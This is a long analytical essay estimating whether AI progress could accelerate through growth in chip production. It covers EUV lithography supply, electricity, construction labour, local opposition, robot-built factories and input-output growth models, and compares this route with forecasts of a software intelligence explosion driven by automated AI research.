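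The machines are also getting faster. ASML raised the rated speed of its current model from 220 to 230 wafers an hour in 2026. It plans a model rated at 260 for about 2028 and expects to reach 330 by 2031 with a stronger light source. That would be an increase of about 7.5% a year from 2026 to 2031. Software upgrades can also speed up some machines already in fabs. Human engineers would make these gains even without AI.

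Patel's calculation assumes only 75 wafers an hour, far below ASML's ratings. At 230 an hour, a gigawatt would need 1.1 machines instead of 3.5, and 700 machines could support more than 600 gigawatts a year. Patel's figure is probably lower partly because older machines are slower and demanding layers need more light than the rating assumes.

Epoch AI's wafer estimates offer a rough check. They put world output of advanced logic at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for the year ending in mid-2025. At 20 EUV passes each, which is probably too many for the older designs, these wafers would need up to 70 million passes. That would take about 120 machines at 75 wafers an hour, or 40 at 230. Chipmakers owned well over 200 machines. Some of those made memory or were used for development, but it would be strange if chipmakers had bought so many more than they needed. Patel's figure of 75 therefore seems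 closer to what fabs achieve in practice, but the limit of 200 gigawatts could still easily be off by a factor of two.

### Why the limit might give way

People have predicted hard limits on AI chips before, and the industry has usually found a way around them. Packaging and ASML are two examples. Van Gerven reports that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid chip boom. It then prepared the expansion it is now carrying out. Fouquet told investors in April 2026 that ASML would avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means", but by October he had conceded that supply would fall short.

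Chipmakers could get around the limit by using **older factories**. They can print 7-nanometre chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that ASML makes in larger numbers. ASML planned to make about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that the world has about as much 7-nanometre capacity as 3-nanometre capacity. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the much newer B100 performs only about three times as many. If some of that difference comes from better design, a newly designed 7-nanometre chip might come closer to the B100's performance.

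Dylan Patel replies that raw speed is misleading, because large models run on many chips at once and lose efficiency whenever data has to travel between them. On some models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips produce about 20 times as much output as its older Hopper chips at the same response speed, far more than their specifications suggest. This is a good argument against judging chips by raw speed, but it also partly supports the other side, because Hopper and Blackwell use essentially the same manufacturing process and the gain came from better design and networking. As Patel accepts, engineers could bring some of those improvements to 7-nanometre chips, though not all. Old factories would probably add a useful amount of compute, but their chips would use more electricity for the same work. Reopening those factories would also be another one-time gain, unless companies built more of them.

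**Higher prices** could also help ASML and its suppliers to expand. Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt data centre they make possible costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would add no more than about 2% to the cost of the data centre, which the AI industry could easily afford. ASML will raise its prices from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*.

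Patel doubts that money could solve the problem quickly. To make EUV light, a laser has to hit each falling droplet of tin three times. The light then reflects off about 18 mirrors, whose many thin layers must be almost perfect. The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors, probably with fewer than a thousand specialised workers. The stages that carry the wafer and the pattern accelerate at about nine times the acceleration of gravity and still have to line up to within about a nanometre. More than ten thousand suppliers contribute to the machine, and a shortage at any important one could delay production.

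However, Patel says that these suppliers haven't tried to expand massively. The forecast of about 100 machines a year therefore partly reflects what cautious companies will choose to do. If they became convinced that demand would keep doubling, they could train more people and build more workshops, and their output in the 2030s could be much higher. Output over the next three or four years would be harder to raise, because the training and construction would take up much of that time.

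ASML can get some extra output sooner through **faster assembly**. Building and testing an EUV machine in its clean rooms used to take about 22 weeks, and the company is trying to reduce this to 15 or 16, The Next Web reports. It is cutting back on tests and moving research out of space it could use for production. If parts arrive on time, the same rooms could turn out roughly 40% more machines. That would cover the increase planned for 2027, but ASML can make this gain only once.

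New technology could change the calculation more fundamentally. ASML's customers report that its latest "high-NA" machines can sometimes replace three EUV passes with one, and Intel has begun using them in production. Memory makers hope to build DRAM in three dimensions around the end of the decade, which would produce far more memory per pass. Other companies are trying to use particle accelerators to make the light for printing chips. Patel thinks a simple replacement for EUV is very unlikely by 2030, but that an accelerator-based one could eventually disrupt the industry.

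China could add a second supply chain. Patel expects that by 2030 China will be making DUV machines without foreign parts, perhaps around 100 a year, and will have working EUV machines but not mass production. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working EUV machine to mass production. China might therefore contribute very little to an explosion that has to happen by 2030, but it might matter a great deal to one in the late 2030s.

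These possibilities make a fixed ceiling of 200 gigawatts hard to defend. They give less support to the idea of a chip explosion, which needs production to keep doubling, because reallocation, old factories and faster assembly each raise output only once. If people do all the building, EUV capacity could plausibly sustain growth of 20–40% a year, but doubling every year seems implausible.

### Electricity, workers and local opposition

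Each year's 200 gigawatts of servers would also need power for cooling and losses, which Patel puts at another 20–30%. The entire US grid can supply about one terawatt, so four years of building at that rate would require about as much power as the whole grid provides.

Patel still thinks that power will be easier to expand than chip production, because there are many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that utilities prefer, and together they could produce about 60 gigawatts' worth a year. But data centres can also use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries. Patel tracks 16 suppliers of gas-powered equipment alone, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders. The US grid also keeps a lot of capacity idle except on a few very hot days. If batteries or rarely used power plants covered those peaks, data centres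 could use about 20% of the grid's capacity, or 200 gigawatts, though sorting out the regulations would be difficult.

Most of these options cost more than large turbines, but electricity is only a small part of the cost of AI. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and Patel calculates that doubling the price of power would raise this to about $1.50. AI companies will pay that if the alternative is leaving scarce chips unused.

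Finding enough workers looks harder. The interviewer notes that a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people during construction. At that rate, building 200 gigawatts at once would take more than 800,000 people, about the number of electricians in the United States. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint", but expects builders to ease it by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers with their power and cooling. Workers on site would then mostly connect the pieces.

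Local residents may not want the data centres. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

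Patel had argued months earlier that permits were a manageable problem, since developers could go to thinly populated parts of Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico, or to countries such as Malaysia and India. That is probably still true of the next few dozen gigawatts, because a company turned away by voters in one town can still buy chips and build elsewhere. But at 200 gigawatts a year, developers would need far more places willing to accept data centres, and a backlash that spread from towns to state governments could slow the expansion even if there were plenty of chips.

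### Very large fabs and data centres in orbit

Elon Musk has complained that Samsung, TSMC, Micron and others are only comfortable expanding far more slowly than his companies would like. The proposed solution is Terafab, a new chip plant that would process a million wafers a month, making it far larger than any existing fab. Intel had joined the project by April 2026, but van Gerven still said then that it might or might not materialise.

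Patel thinks Musk could probably get the clean room built in a year or two, but doubts that a new company could quickly learn to make advanced chips in it. TSMC's process depends on knowledge built up over decades, and even Intel and Samsung struggle to match it. Intel's involvement should help but doesn't remove the difficulty.

Terafab would also need EUV machines. If it made logic and memory in the same proportions as a gigawatt of Rubin chips, a million wafers a month, or 12 million a year, would be enough for about 52 gigawatts a year and would take roughly 180 machines. If it made only 3-nanometre logic, it would need about 400, more than ASML plans to make from 2026 to 2029 if output levels off at 110 a year. A bold owner can build when existing chipmakers are too cautious to, but would still compete with them for the same machines. As van Gerven notes, ASML could then become the bottleneck.

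Musk also wants to launch 100 gigawatts of AI chips into space each year by 2028 or 2029. Solar power is plentiful in orbit, and towns can't vote to block satellites. Patel doesn't expect this to make sense before the 2030s. About 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips need someone to reseat them or send them back for repair, which is easy in a data centre but very hard in orbit. Testing the chips on the ground, packing them up and launching them could use up six months of a five-year working life. Large models also need very fast connections between hundreds of chips, and lasers between satellites would be slower and more expensive than the cables in a data centre.

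Patel thinks orbital data centres could become attractive later, perhaps around 2035, once chips are plentiful and land and energy are scarce. Until then, they would not relieve the chip shortage, because making 100 gigawatts of chips a year would take the full output of about 350 EUV machines whether the chips were used on Earth or in orbit.

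## Whether AI and robots could multiply chip factories

Human builders probably couldn't double chip production every year. In the automation route, AI would do more and more of the building, perhaps first by directing human workers and later by controlling robots that put up the fabs, assemble the EUV machines and install the power plants. Since robots can also build robots, the workforce would grow too.

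In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. After that, robot factories would copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as fruit flies do. Nobody knows how to build such machines, so the case for a chip explosion within 20 years depends on AI-directed workers and robot factories.

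### Human workers directed by AI

An AI system without a body could still watch a worker through a phone camera, explain each step and replan a whole building site overnight. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought get their tenfold figure by multiplying three gains. Better instructions would make the average worker about twice as productive, since the best workers at a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. Better planning would triple the average firm's output, to the level of today's top firms. The number of manual workers would also double as AI took over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

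The factor for firms looks much too high. Top firms also have better machines, better locations and more power over prices, and AI can't quickly give these to everyone else. US statistics suggest that a factory at the 90th percentile gets only about 50% more out of its inputs than the average factory. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom et al., 2019) traces about a third of the spread between factories to management, research, information technology and the education of workers. If AI closed that part of the gap, the average factory's productivity would rise by less than 20%. Doubling the number of workers also wouldn't double output unless the number of machines doubled too.

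Forethought assumes in *The industrial explosion* that workers' productivity follows a bell curve. In the comments, a reader passes on David Manheim's objection that if the best workers are many times more productive than the average, bringing everyone up to their level would achieve far more.

AI and robots would probably help chip fabs less than most workplaces. Leading-edge fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a forum post by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States. AI-directed technicians might prevent some breakdowns and defects, but they couldn't get ten times as many wafers out of the same machines. AI could help more at suppliers that depend on a few skilled people. If it could guide ordinary technicians through the specialist work of making mirrors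 for EUV machines, mirror production could grow much sooner.

### What robots can do now

In August 2026, robots were still a long way from building a fab. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reported that month that some could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models could run robot arms and fly drones. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

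There are also few robots. Forethought estimated in 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. The number of robots of all kinds had taken six years to double. Production could rise quickly if demand did. Epoch AI considers it plausible that companies could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if there were a very large surge in orders.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks competent control is what robots lack. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Operators have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Binder concludes that machines can do skilled physical work if something competent controls them.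 He therefore argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, would soon lead to capable robots.

This is a good argument that robots could do the work, but a weaker one that they would do it reliably. The Samsung engineer gives the example of a robot confusing two similar seals while repairing a machine, which could cause enormous losses. A fab would want at least months of testing before trusting robots with equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The engineer also considers capable humanoid robots extremely unlikely within ten years, but bases this largely on a robotics professor's opinion. The concern about reliability would hold even if that forecast were wrong.

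Binder assumes AGI but says that current systems are not close to it, which is a deeper problem for the chip production thesis. If algorithms stopped improving, AI would have to reach AGI through larger training runs, and more chips improve AI most slowly at tasks where success can't be tested quickly. Robots would help by recording which of their movements worked, giving developers physical data they lack today. Still, AI and robots would start multiplying chip factories much later than if human researchers kept improving algorithms.

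### Robots that build robot factories

A whole network of mines, mills, factories and power plants would have to produce everything needed to build a second one, though no single robot would need to copy itself. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long this would take, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct the machines.

One way to estimate how fast factories could multiply is to compare what they produce with what they cost. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that output had been new factories and equipment, matching the existing stock would have taken about two years. Davidson and Hadshar adjust this estimate to account for the cost of robots replacing human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of making capital, and for automated factories being able to run day and night.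 Better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four. They conclude that the stock could double in about a year or less.

Another estimate starts with how quickly a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive per hour would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories whose cost is spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in one year, which would make the factory part of each robot's cost ten times as high. Building the factories in weeks would cost even more. These corrections raise the payback time to one or two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about one.

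One year is therefore a very rough figure. Forethought's appendix lists reasons it could be shorter or longer, and settles on "a few years". It notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years while demand for them was high. The estimates also assume that the robot economy reinvests everything it makes. In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, a co-author acknowledges that people now reinvest only about 20% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued.

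Another commenter objects that a new mine takes over ten years to go from exploration to a feasibility study, and then more than four years for planning, permits and construction. Robots could dig faster but might still have to wait for permits. However, robots could build many mines at once, so a long construction time doesn't by itself set the doubling time. The objection is strongest at the beginning, before there has been time to plan for the robot economy's growth.

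### A maximum growth rate from industrial accounts

Both of Forethought's methods treat industry as one factory that makes copies of itself. Binder instead keeps about 400 US industries separate and asks how fast they could all grow together. The data come from government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, aluminium smelters buy ore and electricity, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry uses.

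A small example shows how such tables lead to a growth rate. Suppose a robot economy has only two kinds of capital, machines and buildings:

- Making one machine a year requires one machine and half a building.
- Making one building a year requires two machines and one building.

The economy starts with 400 machines and 200 buildings. It uses half of each to make 200 machines a year and the other half to make 100 buildings. After one year it has 600 machines and 300 buildings, 50% more of both, and it can repeat this every year. If it used everything to make machines, it would have 800 machines after a year but still only 200 buildings, so many of the machines would stand idle. No other mix of production can sustain faster growth. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum rate for any number of industries.

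In Binder's version, each industry also uses up materials and wears out its equipment. Robots and computing replace all the workers, while production methods stay as they were in 2017. A robot body costs $30,000, which it recovers in about six weeks if it works around the clock in place of one worker paid $30 an hour. According to Binder, robots and chips make up such a small part of the total that even a tenfold increase in their cost wouldn't change the growth rate much.

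The economy's doubling time depends on how hard its machines run and how much people consume. The table gives doubling times once growth is steady. These times allow for costlier mining, a one-month delay before new equipment comes into use, and a six-month delay for buildings.

| | Factories run at the level they could sustain in a national emergency | Factories run every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
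| Economy reinvests everything | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| People also increase their consumption | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The lower row uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against growth later. The model implies that they would reinvest a bit more than half of the economy's net output, far more than today. That share might be even higher if countries were in an arms race, or much lower if the public wanted to consume more, for example by building bigger houses.

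Delays matter more when growth is fast, because unfinished buildings tie up capital that could be producing something. With full reinvestment at the emergency level, Binder's economy would double in about 11 months without delays or costlier mining, and in 14 months with both. In the small example, adding a three-year delay before any new machine or building came into use would cut growth from 50% to about 25% a year. Three years is realistic for today's fabs but very long for most other factories. Tesla, for example, built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

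Today's economy would also need time to reach these growth rates, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder simulated the transition and found that machine and metal production could grow quickly, but electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. These times are all measured from the arrival of AI that can replace human workers, so we can't use them to work out when an industrial explosion would start.

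Energy is the slowest part to expand. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several-fold, and burning enough coal and gas to replace it would severely damage the climate. At today's costs, an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. Solar power is a constraint because, as a commenter on *The industrial explosion* explains, a panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. Even if that took only one year and everything else were free, solar power would need at least eight months to double.

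Solar capacity could double faster than this. Most of a panel's material is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years, which is unnecessary in an economy that will soon be many times larger. Binder has sketched a solar grid made with thin plastic films that last only one year. In theory, such a grid and the factories that make it could double within weeks. But it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody has yet deployed at scale, so the estimate of roughly two years is a safer guide to the first doublings.

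Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), and commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the model leaves out politics, mistakes and coordination problems, and it assumes full automation from the start. But it greatly weakens the common objection that steel, machinery and power would take decades to double, since they don't seem to need that long if workers are no longer scarce.

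### Whether advanced fabs could keep up

Binder's economy may need few chips. Joseph Carlsmith has estimated that about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. An H100 can do about twice that on paper, so the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 could control about 32 million robots. If so, the robot economy could grow for several years before it ran short of chips. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and at the high end the same chips would control only about 320,000 robots.

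A chip explosion, however, requires the number of chips to keep doubling. A commenter on Binder's series suggested that advanced chip production might be the hardest part of the economy to double every year with current technology. The commenter still considered a fast industrial explosion likely but wanted the bottleneck analysed.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, didn't see why chips would be the bottleneck, because they make up only a small part of the physical capital, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and an economy can compensate for long lead times by starting more factories. Always building for a market eight times the present size would be expensive for the chip industry, but a large automated economy could afford it. Binder acknowledged not having studied chips in detail and said that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector of the data.

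The commenter replied that the issue was whether money could make up for the difficulty of expanding such a complicated industry. Chips might limit the fourth doubling even if they didn't limit the first. I think this is the central disagreement, because small industries can still be bottlenecks.

Input-output tables record how much money a sector needs, which for ASML's suppliers is a very small share of the world's money, but they omit how long it takes to teach someone to polish an EUV mirror.

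The data are also too coarse to show how fabs differ from other factories. The government reports capital for only about 70 broad groups of industries, so Binder's model assumes that chipmakers need as much capital per dollar of output as the rest of the computer and electronics industry. The simulation of the transition merges all of these industries into one. The tables cover US production in 2017, but the most advanced fabs are in Taiwan and EUV machines come from the Netherlands. Binder later accepted that robots and silicon chips, with their long supply chains, might be harder to multiply than energy.

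The Samsung engineer gives a much lower estimate. If AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed and also had capable humanoid robots, the engineer expects that growth in advanced chip capacity would rise from 14% a year to only 17–18% over the next two or three years. Capacity would then double about every four years, compared with a little over five without the AI. A wafer takes months to pass through thousands of steps, which interact in ways nobody fully understands. A fab has to make more chips to find out why some are failing. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment needs weeks or months of test runs.

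Most of these delays limit how soon growth can start more than how fast it can eventually become. If robots began building a fab on the day AGI arrived, they might not finish it within the engineer's two or three years. But they could pour a hundred foundations at once, even if the concrete takes a month to cure. The engineer calls the estimate a guess and names evidence that would change it, such as ASML raising its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

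The two sides are therefore mostly talking about different periods. For the first few years after full automation, the engineer's view seems closer to the truth, because fabs and EUV machines would come from a supply chain that people had built for slow growth. Later, robots could copy the workshops of Zeiss and its suppliers as well as the fabs, and nothing in physics seems to rule out doubling every year or two. But that conclusion rests on the lack of a known obstacle, and no one has yet traced the EUV supply chain the way Binder traced steel and electricity.

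### Whether each doubling would be faster than the last

Economists have a reason to expect a fully automated economy to keep growing at a steady rate. As with Trammell's second factory, a second identical set of mines, factories and robots should produce as much as the first. This property, called constant returns to scale, makes β equal to 1 in the equation for the chip stock.

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Constant returns, which research lacks, are a good reason to agree. Robot factories can keep growing at the same pace by making copies of themselves, while software research has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas just to maintain its pace. Factory growth would slow only if something they couldn't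 copy became scarce, such as land, ore, sunlight or people willing to approve the next site.

For growth to accelerate, production also has to get cheaper. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make things as they gain experience, a pattern known as a learning curve. Forethought collected estimates of how many times output has to double before costs halve. The estimates range from 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware industries and from 2 to 10 for energy. Davidson and Hadshar expect 1 to 5 for robots. When robots and factories cost half as much, the same output buys twice as many of them, so the growth rate doubles.

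The table shows what this would mean if the first doubling took one year and no construction delay got in the way.

| Doublings of output needed to halve costs | β | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 1 | 10 years |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years |

Even slow learning would make a large difference, but learning curves are hard to interpret because output and time usually rise together. If costs fell partly because engineers had more years to think, making the same number of units in a tenth of the time would save less. Robots are also the easiest part to improve, since ten doublings would take humanoid robots from under 100,000 to about 100 million. But they are the least important part, because they are already cheap in Binder's model. To speed up the whole economy, costs would have to fall for machinery, construction and power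 plants, which have far more cumulative production to double. Forethought also mentions the risk that a product with a worse learning curve could hold back the rest.

Past technological progress didn't make the economy better at copying itself. Binder applied the method to older US tables and found that the maximum growth rate had more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, companies replaced expensive workers with more machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. A robot economy with cheap labour could reverse this by reviving some older methods. Combined with better management and less durable buildings, that might allow it to double in four to eight months, but the gain from reviving older methods would come only once.

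One commenter on *The industrial explosion* expects superintelligent AI to have a steeper learning curve than people, because it could get things right with fewer attempts. The authors reply that if AI learns ten times as much from each robot it builds, it makes a one-time gain and then continues along the same curve. They concede that people might reach a plateau where AI would keep improving. There is no data to settle this.

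### What the history of chips can tell us

Semiconductors have the strongest record in Forethought's list, with costs halving for every 0.2 doublings of research effort. The figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared technological progress with the research effort behind it. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors per chip.

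Bloom and colleagues measured how much better chips became, and the gains came largely from fitting more transistors onto the same area of silicon. This is strong evidence for the chip technology loop, but not that chip production would accelerate very strongly, because it shows little about how cheaply a company could build a hundred more copies of the same fab. Leading-edge fabs became much more expensive over those decades and now cost $10–25 billion each, according to the Samsung engineer. ASML's machines have become more expensive too.

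The rest of the economy is a better guide to ordinary production. Forethought uses the same paper to put the figure for the rest of the economy at three doublings, which would make each doubling about 20% shorter than the last. However, this figure, too, measures returns to research rather than experience from making more units. Davidson and Hadshar assume that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots did. This is reasonable for the real world, but it means some of the acceleration would come from better technology, whereas under the strict thesis, all of it must come from more production.

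In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a roughly 80% chance that the chip production loop alone could sustain accelerating progress. This estimate is a judgement, not the output of a model. It seems defensible if "production" includes everything that robots and factories learn along the way, since constant returns already bring β to 1 and any learning pushes it higher. If production methods stayed fixed, the same argument would give a constant doubling time at best. History doesn't offer a close comparison. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth in Asterisk, Matt Clancy points out that earlier transformative technologies didn't cause explosive growth, but none of them could manufacture its own workforce.

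### How many chips the Earth and the sun could power

Energy would eventually limit any such growth. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how many more chips of today's efficiency the world could run. In early 2025, AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising this to 10–30% would allow 100 times as many chips. Solar power on Earth could increase total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow 300,000 times as many chips, an increase of about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's output in space would add roughly nine more.

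AI has already used some of the room for growth on Earth. 80,000 Hours now estimates that AI data centres use about 1% of electricity, so a rise to 10–30% would allow only 10 to 30 times as many chips. The 3,000-fold increase in energy would take around half of all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, a physical limit that nobody would want to reach. Covering all land with solar panels that averaged 40 watts per square metre would supply about 330 times as much energy as the world uses now. Using that figure instead reduces the remaining room for growth to about four orders of magnitude.

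These limits are high enough for an enormous labour explosion, with ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as many copies of today's models. The gain in intelligence would be more modest. If a GPT-sized jump takes three orders of magnitude more compute, four or five orders of magnitude would produce between one and two jumps, assuming algorithms and chip quality stay fixed. Davidson and colleagues think better software could add about 13 orders of magnitude and better chips about six, so chip production has the least room to grow of the three on Earth.

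At one doubling a year, chips would use up five orders of magnitude of room for growth in about 17 years, just within the period that the chip production thesis allows. Reaching the limit set by the sun would take another 30 doublings and a space industry able to build the solar collectors.

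## Comparison with takeoff driven by automated AI research

A takeoff driven by automated AI research wouldn't have to wait for new fabs. Once AI systems could do all the work of an AI company's researchers, the company could run a great many of them on the chips it already had. Whether software progress would then keep speeding up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### When automated research would speed itself up

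Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). A company starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the algorithms, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

Suppose that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, the workforce would become infinite after eight months.

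Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. This requires *s*, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, to be above 1. In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*s* − 1</sup> times as long as the previous one, which is 63% as long at *s* = 3 and 35% longer at *s* = 0.7.

A loop that eventually dies out could still cause a lot of progress. If the first doubling took a month and *s* were 0.7, AI software would become about 30 times better in ten months. By then, each doubling would take more than three months.

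### Where the estimate of 1.2 comes from

Ideas also get harder to find for human researchers, so past research provides some evidence about *s*. Epoch AI compared the growth in the number of researchers with improvements in algorithms. The best data come from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

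In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from 1.4 and make five adjustments:

1. More efficient training can produce a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one. This doubles the estimate to 2.8.
2. Fine-tuning, better prompts and other improvements made after the main training run raise it to about 4.
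3. With a fixed number of chips, researchers can't keep increasing their experiments. This lowers it to about 3.
4. Researchers also can't look for algorithms that only work on larger amounts of hardware than anyone has used before. This lowers it to 1.7.
5. People will have made many of the easier discoveries by 2030, which leaves 1.2.

The range of 0.4 to 3.6 runs from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2. Davidson and Houlden spread probability evenly across it on a log scale, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. Their estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress would accelerate therefore follows mostly from the range they chose.

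Without the first two adjustments, *s* would be about 0.4, assuming the others had the same proportional effects. The case for acceleration thus relies on counting a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of a less capable one, which is hard to justify if those copies can't do some of the work at all.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this way of counting implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread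 the same supply of AI labour over more of them.

On recent trends, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion requires both to be above 1, which happens in 49% of the simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient differ by a factor of ten, and this uncertainty is the main reason the overall share is close to half.

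### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden also forecast how large a software explosion would be. They start with AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They expect software to then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. After that, the pace depends on *s* and on how much further software can improve.

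*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years would. At the recent pace, three years of progress is one GPT-sized jump. Growth in chip production alone would take ten years to produce that jump, at one doubling a year.

This forecast depends less on acceleration than it seems to. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so if software improved eight times as fast, overall progress would be four times as fast, even without new chips. A year at that pace, with no further acceleration, would produce four years of progress. Making ten years of progress in one year is much harder, because returns have to stay high while software improves by ten orders of magnitude.

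The eightfold speed-up is partly based on a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. They were guessing about a research workforce with 900 times today's labour, so their answers are weak evidence. Davidson and Houlden also point out that less capable AI would probably make many of the easy discoveries before AI could do all the research. A version of the model that includes this gradual build-up gives similar results.

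Training time could also slow the loop, since each new AI currently takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month training run to 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain to improve the AI. Adding retraining to Davidson and Houlden's model doesn't change its overall conclusion.

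### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, the researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

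The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using twice as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If they use about six times as much, it is 2.58, and if they don't change the ratio, it is 0.

The table shows how a higher or lower elasticity would affect automated research if thinking and experiments were equally important at first and only the amount of thinking increased.

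| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | Research effort with 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Any elasticity below 1 caps research effort, but the cap can be high. Even unlimited thinking would only double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, whereas at 0.9 it could increase research effort up to 512-fold.

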